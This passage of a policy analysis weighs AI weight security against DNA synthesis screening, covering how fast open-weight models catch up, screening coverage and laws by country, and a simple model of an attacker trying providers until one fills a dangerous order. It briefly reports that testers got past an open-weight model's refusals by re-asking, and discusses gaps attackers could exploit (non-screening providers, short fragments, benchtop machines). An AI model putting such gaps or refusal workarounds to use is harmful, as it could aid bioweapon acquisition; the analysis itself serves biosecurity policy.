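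The level of AI capability that makes a model dangerous for bioweapons is fixed, because a virus does not become less deadly when newer models can do more. The parties that must secure their weights therefore include the first developer to reach that level and everyone who has reached it since.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors can watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In her view, something similar happens with AI, where a task that once required one of the world's largest computing clusters can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an even shorter interval in August 2025, finding that models small enough for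 consumer hardware matched the frontier of a year or less before.

Epoch's September data show how quickly the number of holders can grow. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was the only developer with a model at 150. Google DeepMind passed that score in November, Anthropic and xAI had passed it by the end of February 2026, and the total had reached ten developers by the end of July. One of them, Moonshot, published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151, in April. About eight months after GPT-5's release, anyone could download a model with roughly the same general ability.

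Models also hold the lead for less time than they used to. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has held it for much more than three months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The value of guarding weights depends heavily on how soon an open-weight model with similar abilities appears. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, scoring 157.3 a little over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first closed model to pass that mark.

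Epoch also gives the average gap as 8 points. At 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months of progress, not four. The two figures may differ because one measures the time since a closed model first reached a given score, while the other measures the distance to the current leader, which can jump ahead between open releases. An estimate of four to seven months allows for both.

The true gap may be wider. Epoch cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to well-known tests, which would make them look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as wide as the public tests show. That would increase Epoch's estimate from four months to about eight. The evidence for this correction is thin,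 since there are few private tests and the post describes its data as imperfect.

AISI measured hacking ability instead of general ability. In July 2026 it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up on this measure. CAISI, the American government's testing center, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October the gap on Epoch's hacking index was six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

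None of these figures measures how much models help with biology, and AISI says its results do not carry over to other abilities. The gap for biology could be shorter, since much of what a novice needs is textbook knowledge and patient explanation, or longer, if developers of open-weight models leave dangerous material out of training. General ability is a rough guide to that gap, but it is the best available.

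In early 2025, OpenAI said that models were "on the cusp" of helping novices with known biological threats. It was describing a research tool built on an early version of its o3 model. The finished o3 scores 147.1 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot published in January 2026, scores 148.2. If biological ability roughly follows general ability, the level that worried OpenAI has been free to download since then. In that case, securing weights can no longer keep that level of help from anyone, only whatever the newest models add.

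Users of published weights also face few obstacles. AISI's testers found that safeguards barely hindered them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but they got past refusals by asking again. On tasks that V4-Pro and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly excludes open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

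### What a few months are worth

Weight security is still useful while a model is new. A thief who steals a model on the day of its release gets its abilities perhaps four to seven months before he could have downloaded something similar, and good security denies him that head start. If he steals the same file two years later, he probably gains nothing.

This limits both the benefit of protecting weights and the size of the task. A developer has to guard a particular ability only until an open-weight model matches it, and at any moment few developers are far enough ahead for their security to matter. In the illustration with a 10 percent yearly risk, two developers who are ahead for six months have a 10 percent chance of at least one theft in that time. They then have to protect the next model for another six months, so the work is continuous and never makes the dangerous abilities permanently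 secure.

Toner calls the time between when an AI ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare for what attackers will soon have. She rejects a permanent effort to stop dangerous models from spreading, because it would become more intrusive and less effective each year. But she considers the current buffer valuable and would accept limited measures to lengthen it. Its value depends on what defenders do with the extra months, and on whether AI progress is slow enough for months to make a difference. Toner doubts that the approach would work if several new threats arrived within a few years.

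A longer lag would make weight security more valuable, but more parties would have to act to achieve it. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and other developers, most of them Chinese companies whose business depends partly on openness, would have to delay or withhold their most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot make that happen through their own voluntary restraint. The argument from reach therefore applies here as it does to biodefense, because one developer can undo the others' restraint by publishing a dangerous model.

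Defenders of weight security can also reply that the most likely successful thief is a state, which has good reasons to keep a stolen model to itself. A frontier model is worth more to an intelligence agency if others don't have it, and a government that gave it to terrorists could become their target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason similarly, and worry less about quiet theft by a superpower than about public release. If they are right, many thefts would not help a bioterrorist, and security good enough to stop criminals and disgruntled employees would prevent most of the harm.

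But secrets do leak from capable governments. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, hackers used one of them in WannaCry, a computer worm that shut down parts of Britain's health service. The American and British governments later linked those hackers to North Korea. The agency had strong reasons to guard its tools and more experience doing so than any AI company. A state that steals weights becomes another holder whose security matters, and the developer has no influence over that state's security. In the illustration with five holders, adding a sixth with the same 10 percent risk raises the yearly chance of a further theft or leak from 41 to 47 percent.

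## How much of the DNA supply does screening reach?

Far more companies sell DNA than hold frontier AI models. Common estimates of screening's reach range from about 10 percent to about 80 percent, mainly because they measure different things.

### What each figure counts

In 2025, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization that promotes screening, published a map of the DNA trade that identified more than 700 companies. Namdeo and Ameneiros (2026), in *India's DNA synthesis landscape*, explain that this total includes companies that only resell or distribute custom DNA. According to Zakaria and colleagues, only 69 of the 700-plus companies, a little under 10 percent, have screening that an outsider can identify from public information.

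The true share is probably higher. A company may screen without advertising it, and a reseller may pass its orders to a manufacturer that screens them. But that manufacturer may know little about the final customer, so the buyer may not get a proper check even though the sequence does.

Fewer companies make the DNA themselves. Namdeo and Ameneiros count 111 in the United States, 77 in China and 31 in India, and put India's share of the world total at about 9 percent, which implies roughly 345 makers worldwide. Some of them make only short pieces. IFP estimates that about 200 companies make DNA long enough to hold a gene, with 33 percent of them in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union, or about 66, 50 and 22 companies, leaving about 62 elsewhere. The United States has more makers than China overall but fewer that make gene-length DNA, perhaps because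 many American companies make only short DNA or because the two counts classify companies differently.

The highest figure is a widely repeated estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an association of providers, handle about 80 percent of the gene synthesis market. Five companies founded the IGSC in November 2009, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Its members agree to check both sequences and customers under a common protocol. The estimate is a share of business, not of companies, and outsiders can't easily check it because few providers publish how much DNA they sell.

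| What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Companies that make, sell, resell or distribute custom DNA | More than 700 |
| Companies among them with publicly identifiable screening | 69 |
| Companies that make custom DNA of any length | About 345 (calculated from India's share) |
| Companies that make gene-length DNA | About 200 |
| IGSC members' share of the gene synthesis market | About 80 percent |

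### Share of sales and share of providers

Suppose 200 companies make gene-length DNA, the 20 largest have 4 percent of sales each, and only those 20 screen. Screening then reaches 80 percent of sales but only 10 percent of providers, so the high and low estimates can both be right.

Screening providers' share of sales is the chance that a typical order is screened. An attacker would face the same chance if he chose a provider the way ordinary customers do. But a determined attacker has good reason to avoid the big, well-known companies, so the number of providers that would fill his order matters to him, however little each one sells. In the example, only one in ten providers screens.

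Zakaria and colleagues cite a value of $5.95 billion for the world DNA synthesis market in 2026. Even a provider with one ten-thousandth of that market would sell about $595,000 worth of DNA a year, hundreds of times the cost of the material for a poliovirus genome.

The share of providers is an imperfect measure too. Several resellers may depend on the same manufacturer, so 700 sellers do not give an attacker 700 independent chances. The number of manufacturers is probably closer to the actual number of chances.

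By 2030, IFP wants more than 80 percent of the companies that provide synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers. Because this goal is a share of companies, the IGSC estimate of 80 percent does not mean that the world has nearly reached it. Even if all 69 companies with identifiable screening made gene-length DNA, they would be only about 35 percent of the 200 or so makers. Companies that screen without advertising it would raise that figure, but Namdeo and Ameneiros say that the extent of screening is still poorly understood.

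IGSC membership also shows only that a company has promised to screen, not that its screening works. In the opinion piece *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an industry executive, calls the consortium's arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". In a 2025 audit, 36 of 38 providers, including consortium members, shipped potentially hazardous material. IFP calls the audit's method "hotly debated" but says that unpublished tests developed with industry and government also found screening inadequate.

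### Countries without screening rules

No international rule requires all providers to screen orders. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the Biological Weapons Convention has no rules for DNA orders. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical standard for screening in 2024, but countries don't have to adopt it. How carefully an order is checked can therefore depend more on the provider and its location than on what the customer wants.

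India has a large DNA industry but does not require companies to screen sales within the country. Of the 59 companies that Namdeo and Ameneiros found there, 31 make custom DNA, 21 sell for other manufacturers, and 7 offer related services such as DNA sequencing. Companies do need a license to export genetic material that could make certain listed microbes more harmful.

Indian law deals with the risk in other ways. Anyone who conducts genetic experiments, whether at a university or a company, needs clearance from a biosafety committee and must tell it about any synthetic DNA involved. But these committees have concentrated on preventing accidents, and Namdeo and Ameneiros doubt that all their members have the training to recognize deliberate misuse. A 2005 law also prohibits biological weapons, but it relies on the threat of punishment rather than on checking orders. Although India has no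 screening law, many of the vendors resell DNA from large foreign companies, most of them American, and some of those companies may have screened the orders already.

IBBIS also conducted interviews in 15 African countries. Researchers there reported little or no screening by the providers they used, which IBBIS attributed largely to a lack of clear regulations. The interviews are better evidence about the regulations than about the providers, because a company can check a sequence automatically without the customer noticing, and researchers may well buy from providers in other countries.

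A screening law also needs an agency with the staff and authority to enforce it. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main biosafety bodies on the African continent and found that their training and audits mostly concern the physical safety of laboratories. There are few inspectors, and the agencies that would have to cooperate often work separately.

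### Why many providers do not screen

Zakaria and colleagues conclude that providers often fail to screen because of cost, unclear rules and a lack of policy, rather than objections to screening. In a country without screening rules, perhaps nobody has ever asked a provider to screen. A provider that looks for guidance anyway will find several overlapping frameworks that differ on which sequences are dangerous, and a small company may have no specialist who can choose between them.

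Guidance written for the most advanced providers can make this worse. If the minimum requirement is a system that recognizes AI-designed sequences, a company that has never screened may decide not to start. Zakaria and colleagues would rather such a company began with a basic check against a recognized list and a simple check of the customer's identity, then improved from there.

With free tools such as SecureDNA, checking a sequence is no longer a serious expense. Checking the customer costs more, because someone has to look up the person's publications and employer and check sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, at equal or better accuracy.

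Screening costs have divided the industry before. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed comparing orders automatically with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, without the human experts that other companies used. This method was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and Epstein and colleagues report that the manufacturers withdrew the proposal within months after criticism.

The danger can also seem remote to a provider, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. If someone did, investigators without good records might struggle to trace the DNA to the company that made it. IFP therefore expects some companies not to screen until the law requires it, even when the cost is small.

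Much of the industry would welcome such a law. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in favor of mandatory screening, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from one of the organizations behind the letter. Gammack also asks for enforceable rules. But companies that already screen would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on their cheaper competitors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that regulation could favor large, established companies because they can comply more easily. So although the letter is good evidence that a law would have support in the industry, it is weak evidence of what companies that do not screen think.

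### Short fragments

A provider that screens may still leave some of its products unchecked. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a 78-base piece of the smallpox virus's genome, which has about 185,000 bases, or letters of genetic sequence. Providers reportedly did not screen pieces shorter than about 100 bases at the time because doing so caused too many false alarms. Related organisms share many stretches of DNA, so a short match with a dangerous virus may come from a harmless relative, and someone has to spend time checking.

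This gap mattered less when building a genome from short pieces was very difficult. New assembly methods have made it easier, according to Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio. They now consider gene-length screening insufficient by itself. Their judgment carries some weight because Sentinel Bio is committed to screening and had published its strategy, IFP's field guide, only five months earlier. They remain optimistic about methods that can screen shorter pieces, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it proved less robust than they hoped.

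If short pieces of DNA matter, the count should include companies that make only those. That brings the total closer to 345 makers than to 200. The IGSC's estimated 80 percent is a share of the gene synthesis market, which is only part of the DNA trade.

Existing standards do not fully cover this part of the trade. ISO's screening standard covers gene fragments, genes and whole genomes made of double-stranded DNA. Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, note that it does not cover RNA, although some viruses, such as poliovirus, have RNA genomes. A short piece may look harmless on its own, so researchers are developing software that considers several orders together. Zakaria and colleagues say this work is at an early stage.

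### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside company has to see the sequence unless the machine sends it out for checking. In *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a report for the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter warned that these machines could move DNA production away from the central providers that do most of the screening. She recommended that manufacturers investigate their customers carefully and ensure that every fragment the machines produce is screened.

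Manufacturers can build such a check into new machines, but adding it to older ones is harder. Peresson and Stadler suggest updating the older machines' software where the design allows it, or having the laboratory's institution screen each request before the machine runs. They would also consider exempting machines that are near the end of their useful life or too expensive to modify. Even under strict rules, some machines might run without built-in screening for years.

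The counts of companies don't include benchtop synthesizers that laboratories own. A country could have perfect screening at every provider and still have unscreened DNA production in its laboratories. Yet Joshua and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing these machines.

### Who has a legal duty to screen

In December 2026, no jurisdiction in the table had a law in force requiring all providers to screen. California had passed one that was due to take effect later. The American federal government had issued binding rules, but only for research it funds.

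| Jurisdiction | Status in December 2026 | Whom the measure reaches or would reach |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal policy | Issued in November 2026; full force in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and the suppliers they buy from |
| United States, S. 3741 | Bill | All providers that sell to American customers |
| California, AB 1864 | Signed; in effect from January 2027 at the earliest | Providers and benchtop manufacturers that produce or sell in California |
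| European Union, Biotech Act | Proposal; adoption expected in 2027 | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Providers and users that choose to follow it |
| New Zealand, Gene Technology Bill | Stalled bill | Providers and benchtop equipment |
| China | No national screening rules | Nobody by law; some large providers screen as IGSC members |
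| India | Export controls only | Exporters of certain genetic material |

The White House issued the federal policy on November 5, 2026, replacing a 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA and RNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop synthesizer may run a job only if a verified screening system has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

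A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Under the new policy, the government will test suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied largely on their own statements that they complied.

But an attacker is unlikely to buy DNA with federal money. The policy helps against him only if his supplier also screens private customers, and NTI finds that nothing requires it to. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to bear the cost. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. The policy directly covers a smaller share because only some of those customers are federally funded, though access to the American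 market may persuade some foreign providers to screen as well.

Congress could extend the screening duty to all providers that sell to American customers. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, S. 3741, would do this and provide for audits and tests in which someone tries to get around the checks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two and hopes a law will pass early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

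California acted sooner, enacting AB 1864 on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). It was not an urgency bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), so it cannot take effect before January. The May 2026 version bars gene synthesis providers and manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers from producing or selling in the state unless they follow the federal framework, even if the customer has no federal funding.

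That version also had two weaknesses. It capped the civil penalty at $1,000, which may not deter a company that stands to lose more by turning away business (California Senate Committee on Health, *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers*, 2026). It also recognized only the 2024 edition of the federal framework, not any successor (California Assembly, *AB 1864*, 2026). If lawmakers kept that clause in the final text, California will enforce a standard that the federal government has since replaced. A similar bill in New York passed the state Assembly in March 2026 and then went to the Senate (PRIA, *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers and manufacturers*).

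The European Commission's proposal is broader than the American federal policy because it does not depend on who pays for the research. Member states would audit providers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual worldwide revenue. Companies would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Peresson and Stadler want the EU to clarify how the duties would apply to non-EU providers that sell to EU customers. Unless this is settled, a European customer might be able to avoid the rules by ordering from abroad.

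Britain's October 2024 guidance covers sequences, customers and benchtop machines, but compliance is voluntary. IFP reports that the government has since named mandatory screening a priority. New Zealand's bill would give regulators power to approve and oversee providers, and would make noncompliance an offense. The bill has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening.

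China has no national screening rules, although some of its largest providers belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen. A third of the makers of gene-length DNA are in China, so whether it requires screening greatly affects the share of providers that screen. If the United States, the EU and China all required screening and every provider complied, about 140 of the 200 makers would screen, and only 20 of the 60 makers elsewhere would have to join them to reach 80 percent. If China did not require it, American and European laws would reach about 72 makers, and 88 of the other 128 would have to screen voluntarily or under another country's law to reach the same share.

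Three governments could, by law or regulation, require most makers of gene-length DNA to screen orders, so the task involves far fewer parties than a list of 700 sellers suggests. The argument from reach assumes a similarly small number of parties at the AI laboratories. But each government would have to enforce its rules against dozens of companies, and none of the three yet requires all its providers to screen.

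## Does one provider that does not screen undo the rest?

Many specialists in DNA screening think a few careless providers can make everyone else's checks almost useless. Baum and colleagues, who built SecureDNA, conclude that DNA companies and benchtop machines worldwide need to screen because of the danger of a "weakest link attack". Zakaria and colleagues write that attackers do not have to defeat screening systems when they can "bypass them geographically", so everyone's risk depends on the "least stringent nodes". *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) also calls for universal adoption, because a bad actor can try one provider after another until one accepts the order. Gammack, whose company makes DNA, says one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

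These views are not fully independent. One of Zakaria's co-authors works for SecureDNA and another for IBBIS, where Alexanian also works. Gammack's company already screens and would gain from a mandate. A bigger weakness is that none of these sources estimates how much protection incomplete screening gives. IFP's June 2026 field guide, by staff at Sentinel Bio, does rest on such an estimate, and concludes that screening can work well if about 80 percent of providers screen but hardly at all if only 20 percent do.

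### Deterrence, denial and monitoring

IFP's main objection is that the weakest-link view accounts only for denial (refusing a dangerous order). A refused attacker can try elsewhere, so denial alone looks weak whenever another provider will sell. But screening can also discourage people from ordering (deterrence) and lead the police to those who do (monitoring). IFP thinks deterrence and monitoring contribute at least as much as denial.

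Suppose an attacker orders from a provider that screens, and the provider refuses and reports him. Another company might have filled the order without screening it, but the police may reach him before he tries one. If he knows this could happen and can't tell which companies screen, he may not order at all. This is why IFP emphasizes strategic ambiguity so heavily.

Monitoring requires providers to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. If a provider rejects an order and tells nobody, the attacker loses a little time and learns which company to avoid. Zakaria and colleagues point out that a provider in a country without screening guidance has no clear way to report a suspicious order even if it wants to. Somebody also has to connect the reports. Beal and Alexanian propose a system like the one for aviation safety, in which an independent organization would collect reports from many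 providers and look for worrying patterns. They hoped it could start in early 2027. This is harder between countries, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent them from sharing information about suspicious customers.

Records can help even when screening fails. Baum and colleagues suggest that providers keep encrypted records of their orders, which trusted authorities would unlock only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then trace the DNA to its source, and an attacker who knew this might be afraid to order. The risk of being traced would do little to stop someone who expected to die in the attack or wanted the credit for it.

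### The model behind the 80 percent target

In 2025 the Sentinel Bio staff worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has spent more than 25 years on preventing the misuse of biology, to estimate how risk falls as more providers screen. They used a Markov chain, a model in which someone moves from one situation to another with a set probability for each move. It follows one attacker:

1. Before he orders anything, he may lose his nerve or the police may stop him.
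2. If he goes ahead, he gets the DNA if he identifies a provider that doesn't screen, happens to choose one, or chooses one whose screening misses the order.
3. If a provider catches the order, it may report him to the police.
4. If he fails but remains free and willing, he tries again.

The researchers then varied the share of providers that screen, how well they screen, and the chances that the attacker gives up or gets caught. They found that going from 10 to 20 percent coverage makes no meaningful difference, but protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent. A failure of any one of ambiguity, coverage or effectiveness lets the attacker get what he wants.

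IFP's target is 80 percent coverage, but it says this figure is not a threshold. Coverage of 75 percent would be much better than 30 percent, and 85 percent would be better still. The published curve covers only gene-length DNA bought by mail order. An attacker who gave up on that route might look for short fragments or a live pathogen instead, and IFP wants separate controls on those.

Sentinel Bio provides the model only on request, so readers of the field guide cannot check which probabilities produce the curve. The authors also have an interest in the result. Their employer funds screening projects, including a company that develops new screening methods, and they are campaigning for mandatory screening. A finding that low coverage achieves little supports that campaign. These are reasons to trust the exact percentages less than the reasoning behind them, but they do not show that the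 model is wrong.

### A simplified version

A few lines of algebra can reproduce most of that reasoning. The version below is a simplification of Casagrande's model, with invented numbers, and it leaves out anything that stops the attacker before his first order. It uses four quantities:

- c is coverage, here the share of providers that screen.
- e is effectiveness, the chance that a provider that screens catches the order.
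- i is the chance that the attacker identifies a provider that doesn't screen. If he can't, he picks a provider at random.
- d is the chance that a failed attempt is his last, because the police stop him or he gives up.

His chance of success on each attempt is

s = i + (1 − i)(1 − ce)

If he fails and nothing stops him, he is back where he started. His chance of eventual success, E, therefore satisfies E = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)E, which gives

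E = s / (s + d(1 − s))

Suppose coverage is 80 percent, effectiveness is 90 percent, d is one half and the attacker can't identify the gaps. Screening catches 72 percent of his attempts (0.8 × 0.9) and misses 28 percent. Half of the caught attempts, or 36 percent of all attempts, end the project, and after the other half he tries again. He therefore succeeds 28 times for every 36 times that screening ends the project, so his chance of eventual success is 28/64, or about 44 percent.

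The table gives that chance for other levels of coverage and for attackers who are better at finding the gaps, with e = 0.9 and d = 0.5 throughout.

| Coverage | Cannot identify gaps (i = 0) | Identifies one half the time (i = 0.5) | Always identifies one (i = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 87% | 100% |
| 60% | 63% | 84% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 78% | 100% |
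| 90% | 32% | 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

In the bottom row there are no gaps left to identify, so the attacker has to hope that a provider's screening misses his order.

When an attacker can't identify the gaps in screening, each extra 10 points of coverage reduces his chances by more than the last. Going from 10 to 20 percent coverage lowers them by 5 points, and going from 80 to 90 percent lowers them by 12. This agrees with IFP's finding that most of the benefit comes at high coverage, though the simplified curve steepens gradually, with no sudden improvement after 50 percent.

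If the attacker always knows which providers don't screen, 90 percent coverage protects no better than 10 percent, and screening helps only once every provider does it. This is the minimum rule from the flooded island. If failed attempts have no consequences (d = 0), he can keep trying until some provider makes a mistake, so he is certain to succeed eventually even if every provider screens. The weakest-link view is therefore correct if the attacker knows of a gap or can fail as often as he likes. Otherwise, partial screening does some good.

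The benefit of screening depends heavily on d, the chance that a failed attempt ends the project, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of it. If d were one in ten, an attacker facing 80 percent coverage would succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 44. A rule that made providers report suspicious orders could therefore reduce the attacker's chance of success as much as a large increase in the number of providers that screen. Effectiveness matters as much as coverage because the formula multiplies the two. If the disputed 2025 audit, in which 36 of 38 providers shipped, is a fair guide to the product of coverage and effectiveness, an attacker who could not identify the gaps would succeed about 97 percent of the time.

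The simplified version also shows how much IFP relies on deterring attackers before their first order. IFP expects only a small risk to remain at 80 or 90 percent coverage, but at 80 percent, an attacker's first order still succeeds 28 percent of the time, even if every failure leads straight to an arrest. With d at one half, reducing the overall chance of success to 10 percent would require stopping about 77 percent of would-be attackers before they ordered anything.

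That much deterrence is possible if attackers weigh their odds of success. On these numbers, someone who would go ahead only with better than even odds gives up once coverage passes about 74 percent. A group of such people would produce the kind of rapid improvement that IFP reports. But a determined attacker is the least likely to give up at that point, so 80 percent screening coverage probably protects better against impulsive or cautious attackers than against the persistent one in the argument from reach.

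The number of providers also matters, although the formula contains only shares. With 200 providers and 80 percent coverage, there are 40 gaps. If the attacker has a 2 percent chance of identifying each gap, he has a 55 percent chance of identifying at least one (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), and his chance of eventual success rises from 44 to 81 percent. IFP says that up to five times as many companies make short DNA fragments as make gene-length DNA. With 1,000 providers and the same coverage, he would have 200 gaps to find and would almost certainly identify at least one. A large industry is harder to protect than a small one with the same coverage, as the argument from reach implies.

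### What car thieves did about hidden trackers

IFP's evidence that ambiguity works comes from car theft. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has one, so thieves can't tell which cars to avoid.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) examines what happened when LoJack came to American cities. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack arrived. In city centers, every three devices prevented about one theft a year. Other crimes hardly changed, which makes it less likely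 that a general drop in crime explains the result. Buyers received less than 10 percent of the benefit, because thieves became more cautious about every car.

In the LoJack studies, the first few percent of coverage produced most of the benefit. According to IFP, fewer than 2 percent of cars had the device. IFP's own model of DNA screening, however, finds almost no benefit even at 20 percent coverage, which suggests that a handful of careful providers would not be enough.

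The likely reason is that car thieves steal repeatedly. Someone who steals 50 cars a year has a 64 percent chance of taking at least one with a tracker, even if only 2 percent of cars have one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The tracker may lead the police to a workshop that strips stolen cars for parts, and NBER reports that LoJack led to the breakup of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles alone. The model in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) includes this risk, with each extra stolen car raising the chance that the police discover the workshop. A terrorist who buys DNA, by contrast, needs only one willing supplier and can stop ordering after his first success.

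A later case in Mexico is a better guide to what happens when the gaps are public. Ford had LoJack installed in certain new models sold in four states, including those around Mexico City and Guadalajara, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Thieves could therefore tell which cars to avoid and where the same models were unprotected.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts to compare the years before and after the program began. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, from an average of 247 a year to 128. In states without the program, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, so thieves replaced about 18 percent of the lost thefts by stealing elsewhere. Nearly all the clear evidence of this shift came from the nearest states, within about 320 kilometers, where the risk to those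 models more than doubled. Thefts of other models did not clearly rise anywhere, probably because many thieves were supplying a market for particular parts.

The estimate of 18 percent is uncertain. In the 2008 version of the study, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighboring states had replaced most of those prevented. The peer-reviewed 2013 version is the better source, but such a large change suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

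Both versions show thieves moving to a known gap, as the weakest-link view predicts. But if the 2013 figure is right, most of the prevented thefts did not shift to the gap, even though it was publicly known and only a few hours' drive away. Reaching it took effort, and the local buyers of stolen parts were not there. This supports the idea that inconvenience can keep many offenders from using a gap. It is weaker evidence about DNA, which a seller can mail across a border, and about terrorists, who can't satisfy their motive with a different crime as easily as a thief can.

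Protection can also work when everyone knows what it covers, if it covers enough. Since 1998 the European Union has required every new car to have an engine immobilizer, an electronic device that prevents the car from starting without its key. Van Ours and Vollaard, in *The engine immobilizer*, estimate that the rule cut the risk of car theft in the Netherlands by about half between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. A thief who knew that a car had an immobilizer still couldn't easily drive it away. This suggests that a mandate for effective DNA screening would be useful even if everyone knew which companies it covered.

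### Public lists of providers that screen

Providers that screen would like credit for it, and their customers want to know which providers screen. IFP warns that a public list would also tell an attacker which companies to avoid. Beal and Alexanian nonetheless propose that independent organizations publicly certify providers, as such organizations already certify electrical products for safety and buildings for environmental standards.

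Beal and Alexanian lead the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which defines the sequences that providers should flag. About two dozen organizations already take part. Beal and Alexanian expect the next group to adopt screening standards if certification helps them win customers. Once those companies have paid for screening, they will want the law to make their competitors pay too. Beal and Alexanian expect others to follow when governments issue credible rules, and the last to need to see fines or lost licenses first. On this view, a public list helps build support for a mandate.

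IFP's guide recommends nearly the same laws as Beal and Alexanian but gives the opposite advice about what to publish before those laws exist. The disagreement does not come from rival funders, since Sentinel Bio, whose employees wrote the guide, also supported Beal and Alexanian's work.

To see how much harm a list could do, suppose that 160 of 200 providers screen, some of those 160 appear on a public list, and an attacker chooses at random among the providers not on it. As before, e is 0.9 and d is 0.5.

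| Providers on the list | Unlisted providers that screen | Attacker's chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 of 200 | 44% |
| 80 | 80 of 120 | 57% |
| 120 | 40 of 80 | 71% |
| 160 | 0 of 40 | 100% |

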